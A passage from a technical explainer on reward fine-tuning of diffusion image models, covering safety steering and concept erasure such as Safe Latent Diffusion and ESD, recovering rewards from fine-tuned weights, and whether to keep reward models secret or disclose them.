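MixGRPO adds noise during only part of each run and moves that window as training proceeds. When Sheng and colleagues applied it to FLUX.1, the gap between the samplers shrank toward zero. At η = 1.2, the deterministic sampler scored higher on ImageReward, unlike in the DDPO tests.

### Who has to cooperate

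Training requires both the model's weights and the reward. Adjoint Matching needs the reward's gradient at each finished image, which came to 40,000 gradients in a run of 1,000 updates. The reward's owner could supply these gradients through a remote service without handing over the scorer, and could shut the service down when training ended. With DDPO or the paired-image method, the owner would only have to return scores.

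After that, users load the published weights into the software they already have, and need neither the reward nor new sampling code.

Changing λ is harder with fine-tuning than with guidance. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained a separate set of weights for each value they tested, and adjusting the reward's strength later takes additional techniques. Users can still choose their sampler, number of steps and classifier-free guidance weight, but how much those choices weaken the reward's effect depends on how the developer trained the model. A developer who publishes fine-tuned weights should therefore include the training noise schedule, the value of λ and results for at least one deterministic and one stochastic sampler.

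## Safety steering in image models that anyone can download

Stable Diffusion's developers trained the model on more than two billion captioned images from the web and chose not to exclude images that the dataset's creators had flagged as inappropriate. The model could therefore generate nudity and gore, sometimes when users had asked for neither.

Two research teams soon found ways to steer it away from such content. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) changed the sampling loop, while *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) changed the weights with a method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD).

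The general task, called concept erasure, is to stop a model from generating a chosen concept, such as nudity or an artist's style, while leaving everything else alone. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts the methods into fine-tuning, closed-form edits (which calculate new weights from a formula) and interventions during sampling.

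### A concept to avoid as a negative reward

Both methods start from a short text u that names what to avoid. Neither needs a separate reward network, because the image model already has some idea of what u looks like. In classifier-free guidance, the difference between the prompted and unprompted outputs gives the gradient of log p(prompt | x_t). Reversing the sign gives a reward for not fitting the description:

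r(x) = −log p(u | x).

The tilted distribution is then

p*(x) ∝ p_base(x) / p(u | x)^λ.

Gandikota and colleagues begin with this formula, though they write η for the strength λ.

A penalty like this keeps increasing the reward as samples move further from the unwanted concept. In the running example, let the base model be N(0,1) and let p(u | x) = exp(−(x−1)²/2), so that the unwanted concept is at 1. With λ = ½, the target is N(−1, 2), which is further from the concept and more spread out than the base model. With λ = 1, no target distribution exists, because the reward grows so fast that the total probability would be infinite. Real images are bounded, but a strong penalty can still distort images that had nothing wrong with them. Both methods also use the same approximation as classifier-free guidance, so neither samples exactly from the tilted distribution.

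### The change to the sampling loop

Let n(x_t) be the noise that the network predicts without a prompt, and n(x_t, c) its prediction with the user's prompt c. The predicted noise is the score multiplied by −β, so the formula for classifier-free guidance keeps the same form. Safe Latent Diffusion calls the network a third time, with u as the prompt, and subtracts a safety term inside the brackets:

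n(x_t) + ω·[n(x_t, c) − n(x_t) − μ·(n(x_t, u) − n(x_t))].

The weight μ has a separate value for each number in the compressed image. It is zero wherever n(x_t, c) − n(x_t, u) is at or above a threshold. Everywhere else it is a large constant times the size of that difference, capped at 1. (The printed formula has "max" instead of "min", but the text describes a cap.) This is meant to correct only the parts of the image that the prompt is steering toward the unwanted concept.

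Where μ = 1, the rule with the safety term simplifies to n(x_t) + ω·[n(x_t, c) − n(x_t, u)], so the sampler moves toward the prompt and away from u with equal strength.

The method also includes a warm-up period, which leaves the first few steps without correction so that the overall composition can form, and a momentum term, which strengthens corrections that keep pointing in the same direction.

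By default, u is a list of 20 terms, from "hate" to "cruelty". Schramowski and colleagues offer four strengths because a professional artist and a four-year-old need different settings. The weak setting may leave nudity in an oil painting, the medium one tends to add something like a bikini, and the stronger ones produce something closer to a dress.

To test the method, the team built a benchmark called I2P (inappropriate image prompts) from 4,703 user-written prompts in seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so blocking bad words would have achieved little. The team generated ten images per prompt and used two image classifiers to flag inappropriate ones. The table also gives FID for images generated from ordinary captions. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real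 photographs, so lower is better.

| Setting | Flagged images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

The remaining 9% is probably an overestimate, because one of the classifiers often flags harmless images. FID gets worse as the steering strength increases, but raters in a user study judged the steered image's quality to be equal to or better than the original's about 63% of the time.

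Negative prompting, which many image programs already support, left 18% of images flagged. It replaces the empty prompt with u, which gives n(x_t, u) + ω·[n(x_t, c) − n(x_t, u)]. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* that this rule fails when the user's prompt and u lead to nearly the same prediction. The bracketed term is then close to zero, which leaves roughly n(x_t, u), so the sampler follows the concept it should avoid. Their version starts from n(x_t) instead and falls back on an unprompted image in that case. Safe Latent Diffusion has the same fallback wherever μ = 1.

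### The same signal as a training target

ESD trains the model to produce the negatively guided output by itself. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and repeats four steps:

1. Generate a partly denoised image x_t from the model in training, with u as the prompt.
2. Call the frozen model on x_t twice, once with u and once without a prompt.
3. Combine the two predictions into a target that points away from u.
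4. Adjust the new model's weights so that its output for u moves closer to the target.

The update rule is

new n(x_t, u) ← n(x_t) − λ·[n(x_t, u) − n(x_t)],

where everything on the right comes from the frozen model. The bracket is the same quantity that Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts. One method computes it at every step of every sampling run, while the other computes it during 1,000 training updates and then discards the frozen copy.

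Classifier-free guidance can strengthen the effect. If training changes the output for u but not the unprompted output, the guidance formula gives n(x_t) − ωλ·[n(x_t, u) − n(x_t)], so the push away from u is ω times as strong as in training. Gandikota and colleagues tested with ω = 7.5, which may help explain why λ = 1 was enough. The user's sampler settings therefore still affect how strongly an erased model avoids the concept.

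The choice of which layers to train also affects which prompts the erasure works on. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the words of the prompt influence the image. Its effect is mostly limited to prompts that name the concept, which makes it suitable for erasing artists' styles. ESD-u trains the other layers and works more or less regardless of the prompt. This makes it suitable for erasing nudity, which often appears even when users don't request it.

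### How the methods compare

Gandikota and colleagues generated one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted the images in which the NudeNet detector found exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 such images, and ESD-u reduced the number by 83%, to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on data filtered to remove explicit images, produced 417.

Training on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. ESD needed far less compute and was more effective here, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because version 2.0 also has a different text encoder. Schramowski and colleagues found that filtering and Safe Latent Diffusion worked better together than either did alone.

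Gandikota and colleagues also report that ESD-u removed more nudity than Safe Latent Diffusion. On the broader I2P categories, however, their own appendix favors Safe Latent Diffusion. The table shows the share of images flagged:

| Category | Original | Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | ESD-u, "nudity", λ = 1 | ESD-u, "nudity", λ = 10 | ESD-u, 20 terms, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
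| Hate | 40% | 20% | 9% | 25% | 13% | 17% |
| Harassment | 34% | 17% | 9% | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| Violence | 43% | 23% | 14% | 37% | 26% | 24% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 16% | 7% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Sexual | 35% | 14% | 6% | 16% | 8% | 17% |
| Shocking | 52% | 30% | 13% | 41% | 27% | 16% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 14% | 6% | 29% | 16% | 22% |

Safe Latent Diffusion's maximum setting has the lowest rate in all seven categories, partly because the "nudity" models had no instruction to avoid violence or drugs. But the version of ESD-u trained on the same 20 terms did only about as well as the medium setting. The ranking depends on the strength of Safe Latent Diffusion and the measure used, and the abstract's description of ESD as "on par" with Safe Latent Diffusion seems about right.

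### Damage to other content

Stronger erasure harms more of the model's other abilities. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three strengths and then checked whether a classifier could still recognize ordinary objects, such as churches and golf balls, in the model's images:

| Strength λ | Reduction in nudity | Drop in object recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

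Raising λ from 1 to 10 removes about half of the remaining nudity but makes the damage to ordinary objects nearly five times as large. At λ = 1, FID was 13.68, slightly better than the original model's 14.50, perhaps because the reference photographs contain no nudity. At λ = 3, it was 17.27.

Erasing a whole class of objects is harder. The team trained ten models, each with one class erased. On average, recognition of the erased class fell from 78% to 13%, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78% to 63%. Erasing French horns cut recognition of the other classes to 49%. Erasing churches was less effective, with recognition of churches falling only from 74% to 54%, because the model sometimes removed the crosses but kept the building.

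Artists' styles were easier to erase. Thirteen people rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely an image was to be by a particular artist. The original model's imitations scored 3.21. Erasing the style with ESD-x cut this to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion. When the team erased a different artist's style, the imitations scored 2.92 with ESD-x and 2.50 with Safe Latent Diffusion, so ESD-x also interfered less with other styles. The study was small and tested Safe Latent Diffusion only at its medium setting.

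Erasing a concept tends to make a model worse mainly at drawing related concepts. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found that erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, damaged images of other breeds but mostly spared vehicles and buildings. However, concepts that the model already drew unreliably, such as oboes, got worse whatever the team erased. Training the model to replace the erased concept with a closely related one, such as another spaniel, did less damage than replacing it with an empty prompt.

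### Why it matters who runs the sampler

The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that checked finished images and withheld explicit ones. Users could easily disable it because they had the code. Safe Latent Diffusion has the same weakness because its safety term is only a sampler setting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists how trivially users can disable external safeguards, such as content filters, as a basic difficulty with open-weight models in general.

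A safeguard in the sampler can also be lost unintentionally. People who download a model choose their own software, and the safety term only works in programs that include it, so even a parent who wants the protection may not get it. If the weights are instead fine-tuned to erase a concept, the erasure works in any program that can load the model.

On a hosted service, the provider runs the sampler, and customers only send prompts and receive images. They can still look for prompts that get past the safety term, but they can't delete it. This largely removes the weakness, as long as the provider wants the safeguard. On Lexica, a website that generated images with Stable Diffusion, Schramowski and colleagues tried prompts that they knew the original filter would block. The site produced the images, apparently without restriction. A company that hosts someone else's downloadable model can remove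 the developer's safeguards, as any other downstream user can.

### Does erasure hold when users have the weights?

Gandikota and colleagues state that their method, ESD, "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". This is correct in the sense that the software contains no safety setting to turn off, but it is too strong as a general claim. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), who include two of ESD's creators, note in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that later work found erasure can often be undone.

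Lu and colleagues distinguish between methods that teach a model to avoid a concept and methods that remove its ability to produce the concept. They place ESD in the first group. Three other methods seemed to remove concepts more thoroughly, but a classifier recognized unrelated concepts in only 52–60% of those models' images, compared with 70–75% for ESD and similar methods. Developers who want erasure that is hard to reverse therefore currently have to accept a model that is worse at producing other concepts.

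ESD is still useful for downloadable models because restoring the erased concept takes deliberate effort, whereas Safe Latent Diffusion stops working if a program simply leaves it out. Many unwanted images also come from innocent prompts, and people who write such prompts have no reason to defeat the safeguard.

Concept erasure protects much better if the developer does it before a model's first release, and this timing may matter more than the method. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already public when Gandikota and colleagues erased concepts from it, so anyone who wanted the original could download that instead. Developers also can't recall copies that people already have.

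### Erasure on newer models

ESD transfers poorly to FLUX.1 schnell, a newer open-weight model. The table shows the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found in images from the I2P prompts, along with FID on ordinary captions:

| Method | What it changes | Exposed body parts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 602 | 21.98 |
| ESD | Weights | 419 | 21.60 |
| EraseAnything | Weights | 360 | 23.23 |
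| Differential Vector Erasure | Sampling | 201 | 23.89 |
| FlowErase-RL | Weights | 53 | 21.27 |
| FlowErase-OPD, 12 concepts at once | Weights | 66 | 21.11 |

ESD's update rule also applies to FLUX, although *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls the two incompatible because ESD works with predicted noise and flow-matching models predict something else. The two kinds of prediction differ only by a known rescaling and shift. FLUX's different architecture is a more likely reason for ESD's weak results. The paper's closed-form edits work on FLUX and take only a few seconds.

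*FlowErase-RL* (2026) has the strongest result for erasing a single concept, and it treats erasure as ordinary reward fine-tuning with Flow-GRPO. For nudity, its reward combines a detector's "neutral" score, a double penalty for the "sensitive" score, and a measure of how well the image matches a clean version of the prompt. Training alternates between this reward and a second one that protects unrelated content. The final nudity count uses a different detector from the one in the reward, so the improvement does not come only from fooling the training detector. The model's images also matched ordinary captions better than before, but this is weaker evidence because CLIP, the network that measured the match, was part of the reward.

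The method's side effects grow with the number of concepts erased. After it erased five kinds of object, recognition of the others fell to 71% of its original level. Erasing ten raised FID to 75, compared with 39 for erasing one. The side effects are also larger on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the method cut the number of exposed body parts from 743 to 29 but worsened FID from 35 to 56.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FlowErase-OPD*, reduce the loss of quality from erasing many concepts. They first train a separate model for each of 12 concepts, then train one more model to imitate all of them, using the original model as a guide for everything else. Quality drops only slightly, but the developer has to train 12 models before the final one.

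The result is a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to the original model. Sun and colleagues recover the original during training by switching the LoRA off. If a developer published the two as separate files, users could do the same, and the safeguard would again be optional, like a sampler setting. To avoid this, the developer has to merge the LoRA into the main weights and publish only the merged version.

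### The case for safeguards in the sampler

Sampling-time methods have improved as well. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RASteer*, leave the weights alone and edit the model's internal activations while it generates an image. They compare activations for pairs of prompts with and without a concept, which gives a direction d that represents the concept. During sampling, the method reduces the part of each activation a that points along d:

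new a = a − k·max(⟨d, a⟩, 0)·d,

where k sets the strength and ⟨d, a⟩ measures how far a points along d.

Related concepts share parts of their directions. With an earlier method, suppressing the video-game character Sonic turned the cartoon dog Snoopy into an ordinary dog. So RASteer first removes much of what d shares with a list of concepts to keep.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, RASteer cut exposed body parts from 612 to 13, while ESD-u left 113. It also changed ordinary images less than ESD-u did. (Counts for the unmodified model range from 612 to 796 across these papers, so comparisons are safe only within a paper.)

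Weight editing still works better on FLUX, at least in the published tests. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), the sampling-time method in the table above, left almost four times as many exposed body parts as FlowErase-RL. It erased objects nearly as well, but recognition of other objects fell to 19% of its original level, compared with 98% for FlowErase-RL. These figures come from the FlowErase-RL paper. RASteer's main tests don't include FLUX.

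The main reason to prefer a safeguard in the sampler is that it is easy to reverse, more than that it gets better erasure scores. Jain and colleagues note that a change to the weights is hard to undo after deployment, whereas their method lets a provider add or drop a concept by editing a list. If a safeguard starts blocking medical illustrations, a hosted service can fix it for the next image.

The provider can also adjust the strength of the steering for each use. In *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), raising a scaling factor from 1 to 1.5 removed traces of nudity that remained at 1. A service with both a children's app and a tool for artists could run one model at two settings, while ESD would require two sets of weights.

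Finally, steering during sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged. Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate material from the training data, partly because their method uses what the model has learned about such material to avoid it. They also warn that similar techniques could be used for censorship, and urge anyone who uses theirs to state what it suppresses. Others can easily check this when the sampler's code lists the suppressed terms. Weights edited to erase concepts come with no such list, though researchers have begun to infer from the weights what was erased.

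Like other guidance methods, these safeguards add computation to every run. Safe Latent Diffusion makes three network calls per step instead of two, or about 50% more. Newer methods can add less computation, and *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports only a marginal slowdown. A hosted service can also combine the two approaches, using erased weights for content that no customer should receive and a sampler setting for content that is suitable only for some audiences.

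## What fine-tuned weights reveal about the reward

Fine-tuning lets a developer publish a model that produces high-reward samples without publishing the reward. But anyone who also has the base model can compare the two and learn something about what the reward favored. In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) make this comparison by training a small network to score how strongly one model favors a sample compared with the other. They call the result a relative reward function.

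### Subtracting the base model

Perfect fine-tuning toward the tilted distribution adds the gradient of the look-ahead value, log E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t], to the base score. Subtracting the base score from the fine-tuned score therefore leaves that gradient. At zero noise, x_t is the finished sample, so the look-ahead value is λ r(x). Integrating the gradient along a path between two samples then gives λ times the difference in their rewards.

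In the running example with λ = 1, the base score is −x and the fine-tuned score is 1−2x. Subtracting the base score from the fine-tuned score gives 1−x, which integrates to x − x²/2 plus a constant. This is the original reward, −(x−1)²/2, up to an additive constant.

The fine-tuned model alone would give the wrong reward. Its score integrates to x − x², which peaks at ½, because the score reflects both the reward and the base model's tendency to generate samples near 0.

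Even with two perfect models, some information about the reward is lost. We can recover only the product λ r, because doubling the reward and halving λ leads to the same weights. If the developer combined several rewards, we can recover only their weighted sum. The unknown constant depends on the prompt, as the formula in Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, shows. We can therefore use the recovered reward to rank two pictures of a cat for the same prompt, but not to determine whether the developer's reward scored cat pictures higher than dog pictures.

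Training with the wrong amount of noise harms reward recovery less than it harms sampling. With η = 0.5 and the path penalty, perfect training adds only 0.4 times the correct gradient at the finished sample. This changes the scale of the recovered reward but not how it ranks samples.

Departures from the tilted distribution matter more. Basic DDPO and DRaFT don't aim at that distribution, so after training with them, the subtraction measures how much more probable fine-tuning made each sample, including any side effects of training. According to *Reward Score Matching*, the corrections that methods train on are also biased or very noisy at some noise levels. Some of these errors presumably end up in the weights, and so in any reward recovered from them.

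### Whether a matching reward exists

Nuti and colleagues first prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, exactly one correction to the base model makes it reproduce the other model's whole sampling process. With this correction, the base model's sample follows the other model's path whenever both start from the same noise and use the same random draws at every step. The correction is the difference between the two models' update rules.

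The proof subtracts one path from the other, which cancels the random draws because they are identical. The paths can therefore agree at every moment only if the corrections agree at every point the sampler visits. Fresh noise can take the sampler anywhere, so the corrections must agree everywhere for the paths to match.

If both networks output exact scores, the correction is the gradient of a reward. Each score is the gradient of a log density, so the difference between the scores is the gradient of the log ratio of the two densities. The correction therefore determines the relative reward at each noise level, up to a constant.

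Real networks only approximate scores, and their outputs need not be the gradient of any function. In a two-dimensional version of the running example, with the base model centered at the origin and the reward highest at (1, 0), the correct difference in scores is (1−x, −y). Suppose network errors add a small swirl, (−0.2y, 0.2x). One counterclockwise lap around the unit circle would then raise the apparent reward by about 1.26, which is impossible for a function because the lap ends where it began. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a field implies circular preferences, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

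Nuti and colleagues solve this by projection, choosing the gradient field with the smallest total squared distance from the observed difference. They prove that if the squared difference between the models has a finite total over the whole space, exactly one such field exists, and gradients of smooth functions can come as close to it as desired. In the example, if noisy samples are spread evenly around the origin and distance is averaged over them, the closest gradient field contains none of the swirl and gives the right reward.

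The running example doesn't meet the finite-total condition, because 1−x grows without limit. This doesn't matter here, since 1−x is already a gradient and needs no projection, but other pairs of models could have the same problem. The training loss avoids the problem by averaging over noisy samples, which rarely take extreme values.

### Training the reward network

To learn the relative reward ρ, Nuti and colleagues repeat four steps:

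1. Take a clean sample and add a random amount of noise.
2. Call both models on the noisy sample and subtract the base model's output from the other's.
3. Compute the gradient of the reward network's output with respect to the noisy sample.
4. Adjust the reward network so that its gradient moves closer to the difference between the models.

The loss is

E‖∇ρ(x_t, t) − [fine-tuned score(x_t) − base score(x_t)]‖².

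In practice, they matched the difference between the two models' next denoising steps instead of their scores, which worked slightly better.

The method needs no simulator, and it doesn't need the models' training data because the models can generate samples. It doesn't strictly need the weights either, as long as both models' outputs on the same noisy sample are available. Training the reward network took between 50 minutes and 4.5 hours on a single older GPU, depending on the experiment.

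The finished network scores noisy samples as well as clean ones, so it estimates the look-ahead value directly. Guidance that uses this network doesn't need the usual shortcut of scoring a predicted clean sample.

### Mazes and simulated robots

Nuti and colleagues started with a case where the right answer was known. In Maze2D, a ball has to roll through a maze to a goal, and a diffusion model generates the ball's path. For each of four mazes, they trained a base model on paths between random points and eight expert models on paths to a fixed goal. They then extracted a reward for each of the 32 experts, repeating the process with five random seeds.

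After slight smoothing, the extracted reward peaked within one grid cell of the true goal in 125 of the 160 runs, or 78%. The rate was about the same in the simpler mazes (79%) and the more complex ones (78%). In a smaller test with 10,000 recorded movements instead of 10 million, it was 75%. The reported margin of error of 6.4 percentage points was calculated as if all 160 runs were independent, but each group of five had the same goal.

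The location of the peak is only one feature of a reward. As a stricter test, the team used the extracted rewards to train new agents from scratch:

| Maze | Agent trained on the true reward | Agent trained on the extracted reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 92.89 | 76.45 | 82% |
| U-shaped | 94.94 | 74.52 | 78% |
| Medium | 423.21 | 276.10 | 65% |
| Large | 388.76 | 267.56 | 69% |

An agent that moves at random scores close to zero, so the extracted rewards were clearly useful. They were less useful in the larger mazes, even though their peaks were about as accurate. In those mazes, an agent depends more on the reward far from the goal, where the extracted reward may be less accurate.

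The second experiment used simulated robots that score points for moving forward quickly. Nuti and colleagues trained a weak base model on low-quality recordings and an expert model on high-quality ones. They used the extracted reward to guide the weak model. For comparison, they guided it with a classifier of the same architecture, trained to predict which set of recordings a movement came from.

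| Robot | Weak model | Guided by the classifier | Guided by the extracted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 30.38 | 30.41 | 31.65 |
| Hopper | 24.67 | 25.12 | 27.04 |
| Walker2D | 28.20 | 27.98 | 38.40 |
| Mean | 27.75 | 27.84 | 32.36 |

The extracted reward raised the mean score by 17%, while the classifier had almost no effect. Nearly three-quarters of the gain came from Walker2D, and the guided models still scored far below a medium-quality model without guidance, which averaged 71.44. The same rewards also raised the medium-quality model's average to 78.78, even though the extraction had not used that model. So the rewards captured something more general than the mistakes of one weak model.

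The experts in both experiments learned from better examples, not from a reward. The experiments are therefore good tests of the comparison between two models, but only indirect evidence about weights fine-tuned on a reward.

### Stable Diffusion and its safer version

For images, Nuti and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion with Safe Stable Diffusion, which uses Safe Latent Diffusion to steer sampling away from a list of unwanted content. The two have identical weights and differ only in their samplers. The extraction still works because it compares what the two versions do to a noisy sample, not their weights.

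The team used both versions to generate images from the I2P prompts, which tend to produce inappropriate ones. The extracted reward predicted with over 90% accuracy which version had produced an image. The highest-scoring images were harmless, while the lowest-scoring ones usually contained disturbing or hateful content.

This is weaker evidence than the maze results. The learned reward could tell the two versions apart without detecting harmful content, because the safety term could leave other traces in an image, such as slightly different colors or textures. The high- and low-scoring images suggest that the reward does respond to content, but the paper doesn't report how accurately it identifies harmful images. The theory also doesn't fully apply, because Safe Latent Diffusion's correction includes a momentum term that depends on earlier steps, not just the current noisy sample. Nuti and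 colleagues sensibly call the result "reward-like".

### Image models trained on human preferences

Kang and colleagues provide a more direct test, as part of a paper on better training methods. They examined versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had learned from human choices between images. Methods such as Diffusion-DPO have no separate reward network. They treat

(1/λ)·log(p_fine-tuned(x) / p_base(x))

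as an implicit reward and train the model so that preferred images score higher. This is the relative reward of the two models, apart from the scale.

Kang and colleagues estimated the implicit reward of an image by adding noise to it and comparing how well the fine-tuned model and the base model predicted that noise. The reward is higher if the fine-tuned model makes a smaller error than the base model. They did this for 5,000 pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, and checked how often the image people preferred had the higher implicit reward.

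| Training method | Share of images that beat the base model's on PickScore | Human choices that the implicit reward predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, public weights | 78% | 48.3% |
| Diffusion-KTO, public weights | 81% | 50.7% |
| Training on preferred images only | 80% | 50.7% |
| DSPO | 81% | 51.3% |
| Diffusion-DPO with Kang and colleagues' changes | 90% | 60.1% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points for 5,000 pairs. The first four models clearly generate better images than the base model according to PickScore, but comparing them with the base model is almost no help in predicting which of two given images people preferred. Kang and colleagues' own model does better, but a predictor with 60% accuracy is a poor substitute for the original preferences.

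There are a few possible reasons. Fine-tuning could improve all of a model's images in similar ways, such as making them more colorful, without teaching it to distinguish between two images that someone else generated. The estimate of the implicit reward is also crude, and a network trained on many noisy samples, as in Nuti and colleagues' method, might recover more. Finally, people disagree about images, so even a perfect copy of the reward would fall well short of 100%. Still, extracting a subtle preference from published image weights will probably be difficult.

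### What a recovered reward leaves out

Extracting the reward with Nuti and colleagues' method requires both the original model and the fine-tuned one. This requirement is often easy to meet for popular image generators, because developers fine-tune models that are already public. A company that fine-tunes its own unpublished model can prevent the comparison by never releasing the original.

Ji and colleagues show that a single model can be enough under a stronger assumption. They train a robot controller on demonstrations and assume that, in any given situation, the demonstrator chose actions with probability proportional to exp(λQ), where Q is the value of an action, including its later consequences. This assumes that all actions would be equally likely without a reward. The network outputs a single number whose gradient guides the denoising, so circular preferences can't arise. After they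 subtracted a baseline for each situation, the number worked well as a reward for training new controllers on two simulated tasks.

The assumption is plausible for a skilled robot operator but not for an image model, whose base distribution makes some images far more likely than others. The method also requires training a controller in this form, so it doesn't directly apply to weights someone else has published.

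A recovered reward is reliable only near the inputs used to extract it. The loss averages over a particular set of samples and noise levels, and outside that set the reward network is extrapolating. A reward extracted from landscape pictures may be useless for portraits.

Even a good extraction produces a new network that imitates the original reward's effect on the model. The new network's flaws and exact scores may differ from the original's. The extraction doesn't recover the original network or the examples and human judgments used to train it.

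### Identifying erased concepts

Erased concepts are much easier to identify than subtle preferences. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, compared edited weights with the public base model to find which concepts a developer had erased and how many. Their method takes seconds, generates no images and requires no information about how the developer erased the concepts, but it does need a list of candidate words that includes the erased concepts.

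Deng and colleagues tested 12 erasure methods, including ESD, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and several on newer image models. For every tested combination of method and number of object concepts, they identified the exact set of erased concepts at least 94% of the time. Comparing images from before and after the erasure worked much less well. When ESD had erased five concepts, this comparison found only 16% of them, even with the number of erased concepts known.

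If the base model is public, a developer who publishes edited weights should therefore assume that others can find out what was erased. This helps researchers check for undisclosed censorship, which Schramowski and colleagues worried about. But it could also harm the people a safeguard is meant to protect. For example, if a developer erases people's likenesses at their request, the weights could reveal who asked. Anyone who wants to undo the erasure can also learn which concepts to restore. These risks are another reason to erase concepts before a model's first release, when outsiders have no base model for comparison.

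### Four ways to release a reward's effects

A reward owner can publish the reward, offer it through a scoring service, or let a developer use it to fine-tune a model. In the last case, what the fine-tuned weights reveal about the reward depends partly on whether the base model is also available.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can learn | What can stay private | Who can restrict access later |
|---|---|---|---|
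| Published reward | Exact scores for any sample, and usually gradients | The preference data | Nobody, once others have copies |
| Scoring service | Scores for the samples they submit, and possibly an imitation of the reward | The original network and the preference data | The reward owner |
| Fine-tuned weights alone | The model's behavior, with the effects of the reward and the base model mixed together | The reward, and which tendencies it caused | Nobody, once others have copies |
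| Fine-tuned weights and the base model | An approximate relative reward, and often a list of erased concepts | The original reward network, its exact scores and the preference data | Nobody, once others have copies |

Developers can publish a reward without publishing the data used to train it. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) notes that the developers of HPSv2.1, a public scorer, haven't released its training dataset.

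A scoring service gives its owner more control but can't fully prevent copying. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reviews a decade of research in which people imitated models using only the models' answers to queries. For example, *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes cheap, accurate imitations of commercial OpenAI and Cohere models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. The owner can see every query but, according to *Caliber* (2026), can't reliably distinguish copying from heavy legitimate use.

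### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

Preference data is expensive. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that the ImageReward dataset has 137,000 human comparisons, and describes another with almost 800,000 choices. A company that pays for such data has a good reason not to give competitors a scorer that captures most of the data's value.

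Keeping a reward secret can also make it harder to game. If a website ranks pictures by a public scorer, people can optimize their pictures against it and get high scores for poor images. A copy of a private scorer would let them do the same, and *Can't Hide Behind the API* warns that someone could use an imitation of a search model to push their own text up the rankings. This reason for secrecy applies only while someone uses the reward to judge other people's work, not after a developer has trained a model with it and retired it.

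The main argument for disclosure is that outsiders can find problems that the reward's owner missed or ignored. Three audits from 2026 depended on public scorers:

- Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited 40 features of 100 face photographs, one at a time. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five human-preference models they tested, at 0.64 for PickScore and 0.68 for HPSv2.1. For ImageReward, the correlation was only 0.30.
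- Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, optimized the starting noise of image generators against several rewards. With PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. With ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labeled more than 80% of the images that had originally shown Black people as showing White people after optimization.
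- *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about skin tone. It found that scorers penalize any change to an image's original pixels, whichever direction the change takes, and argues that earlier audits mistook this for a demographic bias.

Because the scorers are public, researchers can test such disagreements. For instance, a penalty on every change would not explain the results for attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues edited faces to look both more and less attractive, and penalizing both kinds of edit equally would produce little correlation between attractiveness and score. They also found a likely source of the bias. In a study, 47 participants tended to rank real photographs of more attractive faces higher, even when asked only about image quality.

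It would be hard to find these problems by extracting a reward from published weights. If a recovered reward shows a strong bias, auditors can check for it by generating images. But a recovered reward that shows no bias is weak evidence that the original has none, because implicit rewards predicted human choices poorly in Kang and colleagues' tests. Publishing weights therefore reveals something about the reward, but not enough for the public to audit it reliably.

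A scoring service open to auditors is a better compromise. The face-editing audit needed 16,000 scores per reward model, fewer than half the 40,000 gradients in a single Adjoint Matching run. A reward owner who can supply gradients for training can also answer that many queries from auditors. The auditors would get exact scores for the cases they care about, and the owner could keep the network and the preference data private, though the scores would also help anyone trying to build a copy of the network.

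## Changing the strength of a reward after training

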